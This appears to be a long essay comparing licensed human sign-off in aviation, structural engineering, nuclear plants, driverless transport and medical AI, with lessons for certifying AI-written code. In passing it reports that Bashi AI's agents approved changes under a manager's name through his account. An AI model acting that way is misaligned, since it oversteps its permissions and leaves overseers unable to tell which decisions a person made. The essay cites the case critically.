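The evidence on cross-checking and incapacitation makes safety a good explanation for why regulators insist on a second pilot. The rule has also lasted because anyone who wants fewer pilots has to prove that fewer would be just as safe, while regulators have never had to prove that two is the right number. That burden of proof protects passengers from untested ideas, but it can also preserve a rule that has outlived its purpose, as the 80,000-pound limit did.

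Liability explains less than it might seem to about why airliners still have captains. The Montreal Convention, the main treaty on compensation for passengers on international flights, makes the airline liable for deaths in an accident, and up to a set sum the family doesn't have to prove fault. Because the airline pays rather than the captain, bereaved families would still have a company to sue if it removed its captains. A French court convicted Air France and Airbus over the Rio-Paris crash, so companies can face criminal charges too. Manufacturers may still like having a pilot who makes the last decision and can take some of the blame, as Elish argues, but it is hard to show that this is a reason for keeping captains.

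Passengers' attitudes probably matter more. In 2017 the bank UBS surveyed about 8,000 people, and 54% said they were unlikely to board a plane without a pilot, while 17% said they were likely to. Such answers could change with experience. Most passengers have been on a flight where one pilot was alone at the controls for a few minutes while the other went to the toilet, and few will have noticed.

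Pilots' unions have a stake in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, but they also know more than most people about what happens there. Their international federation, IFALPA, welcomed the EASA study, saying "our safety concerns are real, substantiated, and now supported by science", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. This goes somewhat beyond the findings, which support the concerns but don't measure the danger. IFALPA also described the result as "not a final verdict".

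Union pressure affected how EASA handled the project. Ferraiuolo (2025) writes in *Final report on stakeholder engagement* that the subject proved "very sensitive" and drew growing attention, especially from professional associations and unions. EASA asked the researchers to stop updating and promoting their own website, and decided they should stay away from public events. The researchers consulted pilots' organisations, but also Airbus, Embraer and Dassault, so the unions weren't the only interested party with access. Nothing in this shows that the unions influenced the conclusions.

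Airlines also stand to save less than the manufacturers' interest suggests, at least for now. Zon and Roelen expected them to pay for new equipment, procedures and training without saving anything, because existing limits on pilots' working hours would still apply. They would save money only if regulators let two pilots fly longer by taking turns to sleep. Pilots in the A350 experiment worried about that arrangement. If a flight could legally reach its destination only because each pilot had rested, waking a colleague early might force the aircraft to land somewhere else, so the pilot on duty would have a reason to put off calling for help.

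Safety evidence, the burden of proof and union resistance all favour keeping the second pilot, though no one can say exactly how much each contributes. The flight engineer's history suggests that unions mainly affect how long a change takes. If years of data from better cockpits showed that one pilot was enough for the cruise, ALPA and its European counterparts could probably delay the change but not prevent it.

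### Aircraft with nobody in the cockpit

The evidence for a second pilot doesn't show that an aircraft needs a pilot at all. Four of EASA's five main concerns (incapacitation, fatigue, sleep inertia and toilet breaks) arise only because a human is flying. The fifth is cross-checking, which two independent computers might be able to do for each other.

The best argument for keeping at least one pilot is that engineers designed today's airliners to rely on a pilot. When the sensors on Air France flight 447 froze, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly. An airliner without a pilot would have to handle such failures itself, or rely on somebody on the ground and a radio link that mustn't fail. It would also have to handle emergencies its designers hadn't thought of. Removing the last pilot is therefore a much bigger engineering problem than removing the second, even though it would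 eliminate the human weaknesses that make a second pilot necessary.

In tests that ended in 2020, an Airbus A350 taxied, took off and landed automatically using cameras and image recognition, while pilots on board supervised. Automation has gone further in small aircraft. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engined cargo aeroplane, with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. In December 2025 an automatic system made by Garmin landed a twin-engined King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave the system in control.

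China's regulator certified EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft with no pilot's controls, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it authorised two companies to carry paying passengers in it. The flights are short, stay at low altitude and are supervised by staff on the ground. A good record on them would be weak evidence of how safely a pilotless airliner could carry 300 people through a storm over the Atlantic.

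Taking the pilot out of the cockpit also doesn't necessarily abolish the captain's legal role. Small commercial drones already have a remote pilot in command. A cargo airline could move its captains to a control room, where one person might eventually supervise several aircraft. That captain would be safe from a crash but might have only a few seconds to work out which aircraft needed help. For international flights, the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation between countries, requires a pilotless aircraft to have special permission from every country it flies over.

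## What a structural engineer's stamp requires

American captains get their licences from the FAA, but engineers get theirs from the states. The states began licensing engineers because the public couldn't tell who was competent. In Wyoming in the early 1900s, lawyers and notaries were drawing the maps that settlers filed to claim water for irrigation, and signing them as engineers. The state engineer, Clarence Johnston, pushed for a law against this, and in 1907 Wyoming became the first state to require a licence. Some other states acted after a disaster. Texas passed its law in 1937, a few months after a gas explosion at a school in New London killed about 300 children and teachers. By around 1950 every state had a licensing law.

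North Carolina's *Chapter 89C*, which dates from 1921, makes the right to practise engineering personal, so an engineer can't lend it to a colleague or sell it with a business. Most states exempt engineers from licensing if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them. The seal therefore matters mainly in construction and public works.

Sealing a drawing makes the engineer answerable for it, but doesn't guarantee that the structure will never fail. If it fails, a court will normally ask whether the engineer took the care that a competent engineer would have taken. A licensing board can also punish an engineer for sealing work without supervising it, even if nothing has fallen down.

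### The Hyatt Regency collapse

On the evening of 17 July 1981, two walkways, one hanging above the other, fell to the lobby floor of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The hotel had been open for about a year, and between 1,500 and 2,000 people were in the lobby. Federal engineers weighed the wreckage and tested copies of the parts. Their report, the National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), traced the failure to the connections that held the walkways up.

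The upper walkway crossed the lobby at the fourth floor and the lower one at the second. In the original design, six long steel rods ran down from the roof through both. At each level the rods passed through hollow steel beams under the walkway, and a nut and washer on each rod held the beam up. Each nut supported only the walkway directly above it. During construction, Havens Steel, the company making the steelwork, changed the drawings to replace each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam and the other from that beam down to the second floor, so the lower walkway now hung from the upper one.

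Imagine two people hanging from the same rope. If the lower one lets go of the rope and grabs the other's ankles, the rope carries the same weight as before, but the upper person's hands must hold twice as much. The change to the rods had the same effect on the fourth-floor connections. With the crowd that the designers had to allow for, the most heavily loaded of them had to carry:

original design: about 20,400 pounds (upper walkway only)

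as built: 20,400 + 20,300 = 40,700 pounds (both walkways)

The original connection had only about 60% of the strength that the city's building code required, but it would have held the about 63 people who were on the walkways that evening. After the change, the walkways could hold little more than their own weight, and the connection failed under 31% of the load that a connection designed to the code should have withstood.

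The Missouri Court of Appeals' *Duncan v. Missouri Bd. for Architects, Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors* (1988) describes how the mistake went uncorrected. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm GCE International, meant the steel company to design the connections. But the firm's drawings left out the loads and gave the impression that its engineers had already designed them. The steel company copied the drawings, so nobody designed the connections. Duncan then approved the change to the rods and told the architects it was safe without doing the calculations. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect all stamped the steel company's drawings of the new arrangement as reviewed. According to *The Hyatt Regency Disaster Revisited* (Rechtien, 2014), a technician at GCE had checked only sizes and materials, although the firm's policy called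 for a detailed check of a connection this critical.

Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the structural drawings. In 1984 Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Gillum, Duncan and the firm. A state commission heard evidence for 27 days and issued a 442-page decision, which found Duncan grossly negligent. It held Gillum responsible for Duncan's mistakes because he had sealed the drawings, and also found Gillum grossly negligent for sealing a crucial drawing without reviewing it or making sure that somebody else had. The board then revoked all three licences, and the appeal court upheld the revocations in 1988.

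Gillum argued that engineers customarily relied on the steel company to design such connections. The court replied that custom couldn't override the licensing statute, which made whoever sealed the plans responsible for the whole engineering project, including parts others had designed. The engineers also objected to being punished over the rods, which were too weak to meet the code but hadn't broken. The court held that a licensing board, unlike someone suing for damages, doesn't have to show that a mistake caused the accident. It added that the care an engineer owes rises with the harm a bad design could do.

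The error got past the seal requirement even though both engineers had the authority to reject the change. But because of the seal, Gillum couldn't pass the responsibility to an employee, a contractor or the habits of the trade. Elish describes scapegoats who take the blame for systems they barely control, whereas Gillum, as president of his firm, had the time, staff and power to get one connection checked. A verifier who signed for AI-written code after spending three minutes on each change could carry the same liability without having had the chance to check the code properly.

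### Responsible charge, element by element

An engineer may seal only work done under their responsible charge, meaning their direct control and personal supervision. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *Rules of Professional Conduct* (2023), in force since May 2024, require an engineer who delegates work or takes over somebody else's to have full professional knowledge of that work and control over it.

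Control means having the authority to change, reject or approve the work, and using it "throughout the development of the work" as well as at the end. An engineer might reject a building's framing while it is still a sketch, when changing it takes an afternoon instead of a month. Someone directing AI agents could do the same by approving the design of a payment system before the agents write it, since approving only the finished code would be too late.

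The engineer must also be personally aware of the scope of the work, its limitations and any special requirements. At the Hyatt, that would have included knowing that if one connection failed, the others couldn't carry its load.

Answering questions is probably the hardest requirement to fake. The engineer must be able to explain the engineering decisions in enough detail to show a command of the work, and an investigator can test this by asking. For software, an investigator might ask why a payment program retries after a failure and what stops it from charging the customer twice. Claude Code's team says nobody keeps a complete picture of the program in mind. If so, nobody could pass such a test for the whole program, though someone might for one part.

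Finally, the engineer must accept full responsibility and be able to prove responsible charge with calculations, drawings and other records. Bashi AI, the startup whose agents approved changes under a manager's name, would have failed this requirement because nobody could work out afterwards which decisions the manager had made.

Before 2024, North Carolina engineers could take responsible charge only of their own employees' work. Tripp (2024), in *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, explains that they can now take responsible charge of work by subcontractors and other outsiders, but must keep records of how they did so. Tripp, the board's lawyer, also repeats ten questions that a former board member devised as a test. Several would suit AI agents with little change, such as whether the engineer set the criteria, stayed involved from start to finish, and knew the capabilities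 and methods of whoever did the work. Another is whether the engineer trained whoever did the work. A company using somebody else's AI model usually hasn't trained it.

When overruling an engineer's judgement endangers the public, the engineer must warn the employer, the client and any appropriate regulator. A code reviewer at an ordinary software company has no such duty, and might be sacked for giving the same warning.

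Two or more professionals can seal the same drawing in North Carolina if each adds a note stating which part they are responsible for. Dividing responsibility this way is fairer than making one person responsible for everything, but it can leave gaps. An article from the State of Minnesota describes a building project on which the engineer for the precast concrete took responsibility for the components but not for the whole system. A review found that no licensed engineer was in responsible charge of the overall structure, and the parties quickly corrected this. A program assembled from hundreds of other people's libraries could easily have the same gap.

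Boards enforce the rule, but penalties vary widely. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors' *The North Carolina Bulletin* (2025) reports that one engineer lost a licence for sealing work without responsible charge, violating a board order and failing to cooperate with the investigation. Another engineer, who sealed work without responsible charge, made untruthful statements to the board and worked with an unlicensed firm, received a reprimand, an ethics course and a $2,500 penalty. The board can fine an engineer at most $5,000, so losing the licence is the more serious penalty.

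### Why reading the finished work doesn't count

*Responsible Charge*, from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), states the principle more bluntly than North Carolina does. It says an engineer must be involved "from conception to completion", and that reviewing documents after somebody else has prepared them isn't enough. A certifying verifier who only read finished AI-written code would fail this test, however carefully they read it.

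The society applied the principle in Case 20-2. A public agency's staff had decided how to repair its underground utility lines and hired a consulting firm to draw the plans. The agency then asked the firm's engineer to seal them. The engineer was qualified to design such repairs and had reviewed the drawings, but had made none of the engineering decisions and never received data on the lines' condition. NSPE ruled that sealing the drawings would be unethical, and that expecting outside engineers to do this could amount to plan stamping. It thought the agency's own engineers should seal the drawings.

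The engineer in that case could check that the drawings matched the agency's instructions, but not that the instructions suited the pipes. Someone reviewing finished code has a similar problem when a requirement is wrong or missing. But a reviewer can run a program on thousands of difficult inputs, which nobody can do with a drawing, so late review can achieve more in software than in construction. It still depends on the reviewer knowing what the program is supposed to do.

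NSPE's definition isn't law, and some states are more lenient. Utah's statute, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, lets an engineer seal plans prepared by another licensed engineer or architect, or by a person exempt from licensing, if the sealing engineer reviews them thoroughly and makes any necessary corrections. A legislature that wanted people to certify finished code could start from Utah's wording, though an AI system probably wouldn't count as an exempt person.

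### Three ethics rulings, from large offices to AI

The society's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions that apply the society's code of ethics to cases involving unnamed engineers. The board can't revoke a licence, but its opinions show how the profession's standard changed as one person became able to produce more work.

NSPE's *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer* (Case 86-2) describes a chief engineer at a large firm who sealed plans prepared by other people, some licensed and some not. The chief engineer helped set the design concept and requirements, reviewed elements of the design during each project and answered technical questions. There were too many projects to check every design in detail, so the chief engineer trusted the people the firm had hired. The board ruled this unethical. It read the code's phrase "direction and control" strictly, and said that each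 technical part should bear the seal of the qualified engineer who prepared it. Where unlicensed staff did the work, a licensed engineer had to supervise them directly and seal the result.

Many engineers complained that this would put much of the profession in breach of the code. In 1990 the board used a case about computers to soften its position. NSPE's Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*, concerned one engineer who sealed plans they had made with computer-aided drafting and design software, and another who sealed plans that people under their direction had made with it. The board found that both had acted ethically. It warned against using software as a "crutch or substitute for judgement", and against accepting a solution the engineer didn't fully understand because the system had been right before. Engineers didn't have to prepare the plans personally, but they had to be competent, direct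 the work, take full responsibility and review the plans "in some detail". The board said it would now apply the same test to the chief engineer of 1986, because the code shouldn't impose an impossible standard.

That was a sensible correction, since a large office can't work if its most senior engineer redoes everyone's calculations. It also shows how the volume of work can weaken a standard. The board found that the stricter rule didn't match what engineers did, not that a lighter check was just as safe. A rule requiring a named person to review AI-written code in detail would soon come under the same pressure, and the amount of review that counts as "some detail" could shrink a lot before people agreed it was too little.

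In NSPE's Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer had to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to design changes to a site's infrastructure. The engineer's mentor, who used to check drafts, had retired. The engineer gave the client's information to an unfamiliar AI tool to draft the report, then checked the key facts against journal articles and reworded parts of the text. The engineer also used AI-assisted software to produce the plans, but gave them only a cursory review. The client found that the plans had mismatched dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

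The board judged the two documents separately. It found that the report was under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer was competent and had checked it thoroughly. But the engineer had put the client's private information into the tool without permission and hadn't cited the necessary technical sources, so the board called this use of AI partly unethical. The board did not object in principle to using AI for the plans, but it found that the engineer had acted unethically by sealing them without keeping responsible charge. It compared AI to an intern and said the engineer should set constraints for it, and should challenge and understand its proposals before accepting them. The board found no general duty to tell the client about the AI but encouraged disclosure when AI plays a substantial part.

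The board's reasoning is not entirely consistent. It quotes the society's rule that reviewing documents after they are prepared doesn't count as responsible charge, yet it accepts a report that the engineer mostly checked after an AI had drafted it. The difference may be that the engineer had studied the site for over a year, chosen the information given to the AI and refined the prompts. If so, a person could take responsible charge of AI-written code without watching every line appear, provided they knew the problem well, set the constraints and then checked the result thoroughly. The same engineer was competent in the subject but still produced the defective plans, so knowing the subject wasn't enough by itself.

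### What licensing boards require of engineers who use AI

State boards have mostly fitted AI into the existing rules. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), their national body and the writer of the licensing exams, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), a January letter from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, reproduces it. Under the statement, engineers remain responsible for decisions, mustn't use AI to work outside their competence, and must check its output independently before using it. They should also document the methods, data and assumptions behind a result. NCEES urges state boards to write their own guidelines or rules. Idaho's board told engineers that the statement wasn't law or a rule there, but that the board had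 noticed a national increase in plans and analyses made with AI.

North Carolina's board went further in July 2025, when it approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. Under the guidelines, engineers should give an AI tool only data they have verified, and keep records of what went in, what came out and how they checked it. They must also be capable of "reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

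How strict the requirement is depends on what "reproducing" means. If an engineer can satisfy the board by running an AI's design through a conventional analysis program and getting matching results, the requirement is demanding but practical. If the engineer must be able to produce the same design without AI, the requirement also protects skills that might otherwise fade. In software, this stricter version would work for a senior programmer approving one change, but nobody could reproduce Anthropic's 30,000 changes a day. It would also exclude juniors who had only ever programmed with AI, unless firms taught them to program without it.

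These guidelines interpret North Carolina's binding rule on responsible charge, which applies whatever tool an engineer uses. Guidance elsewhere is uneven. In Canada, PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) sets out expectations for engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador but lets them decide what counts as substantive professional practice. Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, expects American guidance to stay inconsistent for some time. Writing in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Cornett advises investigators to ask whether AI was the right tool and whether the engineer used it properly and took full responsibility, rather than treat its use as an offence in itself. Cornett recommends that firms start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence before they use it on work an engineer will seal.

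A national rule doesn't seem close. NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026) lists 96 motions for the council's annual meeting in August 2026. None has AI in its title, though many titles give only the number of the provision to be amended. Even if the council changed its model law, each state would have to adopt the change.

### Stolen seals

A seal protects the public only if the engineer named on it applied it. The Maryland Board for Professional Engineers' *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers* describes a sharp rise in misuse, much of it through the freelance marketplaces Fiverr and Upwork. In one case, the use of three engineers' seals on freelance work was traced to Bangladesh. In another, a person claiming to be a professional engineer lived in Ukraine and had no Maryland licence.

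Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for North Carolina's board, describes a fraud in which a customer posts a job on a marketplace and a freelancer with a false profile wins it and delivers plans, often bearing a real engineer's licence number. The fraud is usually discovered when a building inspector or someone else asks about the work. The marketplace may remove the profile, but the freelancer can create another. Evans reports that people have also used AI to forge documents. Unlicensed people accounted for 35% of the board's 164 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, though that figure covers every kind of unlicensed practice, not only stolen seals.

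Engineers can also lose control of a seal through carelessness. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Care of Digital Seal* (2020) warns against leaving a seal image in an editable drawing file, because the seal stays there even if someone later changes the drawing. Letting other people produce sealed documents at will breaks the board's rules. Bashi's agents, who could use their manager's account, were in much the same position as a drafter with the boss's rubber stamp.

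Maryland's board recommends digital signatures. A program computes each signature from the exact contents of a file and a secret key that only the signer should hold, so altering the file makes the signature invalid. Software firms already use this method to show that a program comes from them and that nobody has tampered with it. A certifying verifier could sign a specific version of a program more securely than most engineers seal a drawing. The signature would be weak evidence of the verifier's approval if an AI agent could use the key, and it wouldn't show that the verifier had understood what they signed.

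### A second engineer who starts again

Germany adds a separate check for larger and riskier buildings. A *Prüfingenieur*, or checking engineer, examines the designer's structural calculations and drawings before construction goes ahead. The details vary by state, but the checker is an experienced engineer whom the state has recognised for this work and who had no part in the design. Regulations set the fee, so clients can't shop around for the cheapest check. The checker often recalculates the critical parts independently and may also inspect the site. The designer remains responsible for the design.

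In Britain, the check on a road bridge depends on how complex the bridge is. Another engineer from the same team can check a simple structure, but a separate organisation must check the most complex ones. The levels for aircraft software are similar, with more independent checking where a failure could do more harm.

An independent check of the Hyatt's original drawings should have found that a connection had only 60% of the required strength. It would have missed the change to the rods unless the checker also saw the steel company's later drawings. An independent check can also be done badly. In March 2018 a pedestrian bridge under construction at Florida International University fell onto a busy road, killing six people. A second firm had checked the design. The National Transportation Safety Board found that this firm had analysed the finished bridge but not the stages of its construction,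 and had missed the designers' errors in calculating the strength of a critical connection. The firm also lacked the state's qualification for such a check.

The German model of independent checking better suits someone who arrives after AI agents have written a program. Arriving late disqualifies an engineer under responsible charge, but it can help an independent checker, as it helped the fresh copy of the AI model in Sion and April's experiment.

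But a *Prüfingenieur* checks the work of a designer who already answers for it. If AI agents write the program and the checker is the only human who takes responsibility, the checker is doing both jobs and is no longer independent. Software that could kill people would therefore need two people. One would take responsible charge by approving the requirements, setting the agents' limits and following the design as it develops. The other, from outside the company, would check the requirements and the most dangerous parts from scratch, and could hold up the release.

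The outside checker couldn't examine every change, but changes like the one at the Hyatt should probably go back for another check. The new rods looked like a minor manufacturing detail, yet they changed which part carried the load. In software, the equivalent might be a small edit that lets a harmless feature reach the payment system. The person in responsible charge would have to notice that such an edit matters and send it to the checker.

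## Where other industries kept or dropped the licensed human

Captains and structural engineers both kept their roles, so those two cases can't show what makes such roles disappear. Lift operators lost theirs. The economist James Bessen found that lift operator was the only one of 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. But his count excludes cases where a machine takes over one decision and leaves people the rest of the job, which is how automation has usually entered medicine.

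### Reactor operators

Automatic systems can shut down a nuclear reactor within seconds, but US rules still require licensed people at the controls. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded in 1983 by setting a minimum number of licensed operators for every shift, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. A plant running a single reactor needs two operators and two senior operators, who supervise.

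The NRC's *Information Notice No. 95-23* (1995) describes a violation of the rule at the H. B. Robinson plant, where all the licensed operators left the area around the controls for 5 to 10 seconds while the reactor was at full power. An adviser who had no operator's licence noticed and told the operator who had left last that he had to stay.

New reactors can now follow a different, optional set of rules called Part 53, which took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors and proposes streamlined path*. Part 53 divides plants by whether they need people to keep them safe in an accident. A plant is classed as "self-reliant" only if, among other tests, it meets the safety criteria "without reliance upon human action", according to the eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*.

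At self-reliant nuclear plants, "generally licensed" operators replace individually licensed ones, according to Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*. Operators at other plants still need individual licences. A general licence covers a whole category of people, so the NRC doesn't license each one separately. Under the eCFR's *Cessation of individual applicability*, the general licence stops applying to anyone who leaves the job. Companies also propose how many operators a plant should have, based on its design.

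The generally licensed operator keeps some authority. The eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* allow only licensed people to work the controls, and require one of them to approve any emergency action that departs from the plant's licence conditions. But an automatic system may adjust the plant's output to match demand, and may block an unsafe demand. A further proposal would allow very small reactors to be operated remotely or autonomously, and Power Magazine reports that it could let one licensed operator oversee a whole fleet.

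The new framework is good evidence of what regulators care about, because both classes have the same regulator and industry and differ mainly in whether safety depends on a person. Companies will take years to build plants under the framework, so it doesn't yet show that the lighter licence is safe.

### One radiologist instead of two

In much of Europe, two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI could make most of the second readings unnecessary. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to AI-supported screening, in which software first scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. Two radiologists then read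 the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the others.

In one trial, radiologists working with AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women who didn't have cancer. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, often because screening missed them. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 women against 93. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. Earlier results showed that AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

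A radiologist still read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, so the results support removing many second readings but provide little evidence about removing the first. Testing that would be slow, because a missed cancer can't be distinguished from a correct all-clear until the woman falls ill or returns for screening. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), and its full results came out in January 2026, when the software it had tested was several years old.

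### Taxis with nobody at the wheel

A taxi driver needs a licence and is responsible for running a red light. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs taxis in several American cities with no driver to hold responsible. Its remote staff give guidance when the software can't determine what to do, but the software still drives the car. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but couldn't issue a ticket because there was no driver. A state law that took effect in July 2026 lets officers issue a notice to the company instead.

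Suspending a company's permit can stop a whole fleet of driverless cars, which gives regulators more power than they have when they suspend one driver's licence. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had withheld information about the crash, and General Motors closed the taxi business a year later.

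Driving is also easier to measure than most licensed work. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that in 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had on similar roads. Deaths alone are harder to compare because the US has only a little more than one road death per 100 million miles. Even no deaths over Waymo's distance would have been weak evidence that its cars cause fewer than human drivers do.

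Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for driving from a person to a company. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, must answer for how the vehicle drives, and the vehicle must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". If nobody on board is in charge, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey. If somebody is in the driving seat, the Act protects them from prosecution for how the car drives itself, although they must take over when the car gives proper warning. This avoids much of the unfairness that Elish describes, in which the nearest person is blamed for what a machine did. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

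The Act still allows regulations that require a company to nominate an individual who is responsible for the information it gives the government. If the company hides or misstates facts about safety, prosecutors can charge the nominee as well as the company. The nominee then has to show that they took reasonable care. They don't have to approve the driving software personally. A similar role would be practical for AI-written code, because one person could do it no matter how many changes the agents made.

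Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" outside the car who can switch off its self-driving system and approve unusual manoeuvres that the car proposes, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. The supervisor needs a driving licence and technical training, such as an engineering degree, but doesn't have to watch the car constantly. If the car can't continue lawfully, it must stop somewhere safe by itself. The vehicle's keeper must insure the supervisor against liability. Unlike the German supervisor, the British nominee has no authority over the car, but can be prosecuted for a false safety claim.

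### Lifts and metro trains

Early lift operators controlled the car's speed by hand, lined the car up with each floor and worked the doors. Some American cities licensed them. Push-button lifts existed by the early 1900s, but operators in large buildings kept their jobs for decades, partly because passengers were nervous about riding alone. In September 1945, lift operators and other building workers in New York went on strike and kept more than a million people from work. The strike gave owners another reason to buy automatic lifts, and most operator jobs were gone within a few decades.

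Lifts were well suited to automation. A car moves along fixed rails, locks keep it from moving while the doors are open, and a mechanical brake grips the rails if it goes too fast. At worst, a fault usually leaves passengers waiting between floors for a mechanic. Many American states license lift mechanics and require regular inspections, so qualified people still approve the equipment even though lifts no longer need operators.

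Metro drivers had more power than lift operators, and the results have varied by city. Lille, in France, opened a driverless metro in 1983. Between 2007 and 2012, Paris converted its busy Line 1 to driverless trains after more than a century with drivers. The operator installed platform doors to keep people off the track and agreed with the unions to move drivers to other work. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since 1968, but a member of staff still sits in the cab, works the doors and starts the train.

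Automation was not enough to remove train drivers in London. The city's unions strongly oppose driverless trains, and London would also have to buy new trains and signalling and fit platform doors in old, curved stations. Transport for London has judged these changes poor value. It's hard to say which obstacle matters more. Paris shows that a strong union doesn't always prevent driverless trains, particularly if nobody loses their job.

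In June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Seaside Line set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14 people. A broken wire had kept the command to change direction from reaching the motors. The operator put drivers on board for about three months, fixed the fault and resumed driverless service.

### Medical decisions without a clinician

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen people with diabetes for retinal damage that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. No doctor has to interpret the photographs. In the main trial, the software correctly identified 87% of patients with the disease and 91% of those without it. The FDA has since cleared competing systems.

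Several features made this decision easier to hand over to software. Researchers could check the software's results against experts' grades of the same eyes. The disease usually develops slowly, so a later test may catch what the first one missed. The maker accepted liability for the software's diagnoses and bought malpractice insurance. Many patients had been skipping their yearly eye exam, so the system often screened people who would otherwise have gone unscreened, and it sent specialists more patients to treat.

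Utah is testing AI on a broader decision. Since January 2026, patients there have been able to ask an AI service called Doctronic to renew any of about 190 common medicines for $4. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that doctors check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before a prescription goes out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system is supposed to handle renewals alone and call a clinician only when its rules require it.

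In August, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* described the pilot as still in its first phase, with doctors still involved. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors reviewing those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. Doctronic also reports 97% agreement, counting a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. A second pilot, run by the company Legion, has stricter conditions. Utah's Office of AI Policy requires more than 98% agreement over Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% over the next 1,000, thresholds that neither of Doctronic's figures would meet.

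In more recent data, covering January to September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, according to Nonalgorithmic. Doctors flagged safety concerns in 13 renewals where both reviewers disagreed with the AI. Researchers reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that they found no public evidence that the system could see laboratory results or doctors' notes, and warned that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." For instance, a patient may need a blood test before a thyroid medicine is renewed, but the system can't alert a doctor to an overdue test if its data don't show that the test is overdue.

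ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the head of Utah's medical licensing board learned of the state's AI prescribing pilot from the news. Eleven board members then asked the state to halt it. The American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for continued physician oversight. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board. In October it authorised another system to write first prescriptions for acne, though KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) notes that a doctor must review every case.

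Utah is relaxing the licence requirement for prescription renewals while it is still unclear who would be liable for a harmful one. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the state's promise not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company keeps to its contract. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but its terms of service cap damages and send disputes to private arbitration. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts hadn't settled the question of liability because nobody had brought it before them.

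### The sedation machine few hospitals used

The Sedasys machine, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave patients the sedative propofol during examinations of the bowel or stomach and monitored their vital signs. It allowed a nurse to attend the patient in place of an anaesthesiologist, a doctor who specialises in anaesthesia. An expert panel recommended approval in 2009, but the FDA rejected the machine in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists supported the rejection. Becker's Hospital Review's *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* lists the society's objections, which included a lack of safety data and that the machine could not prevent or manage a loss of consciousness.

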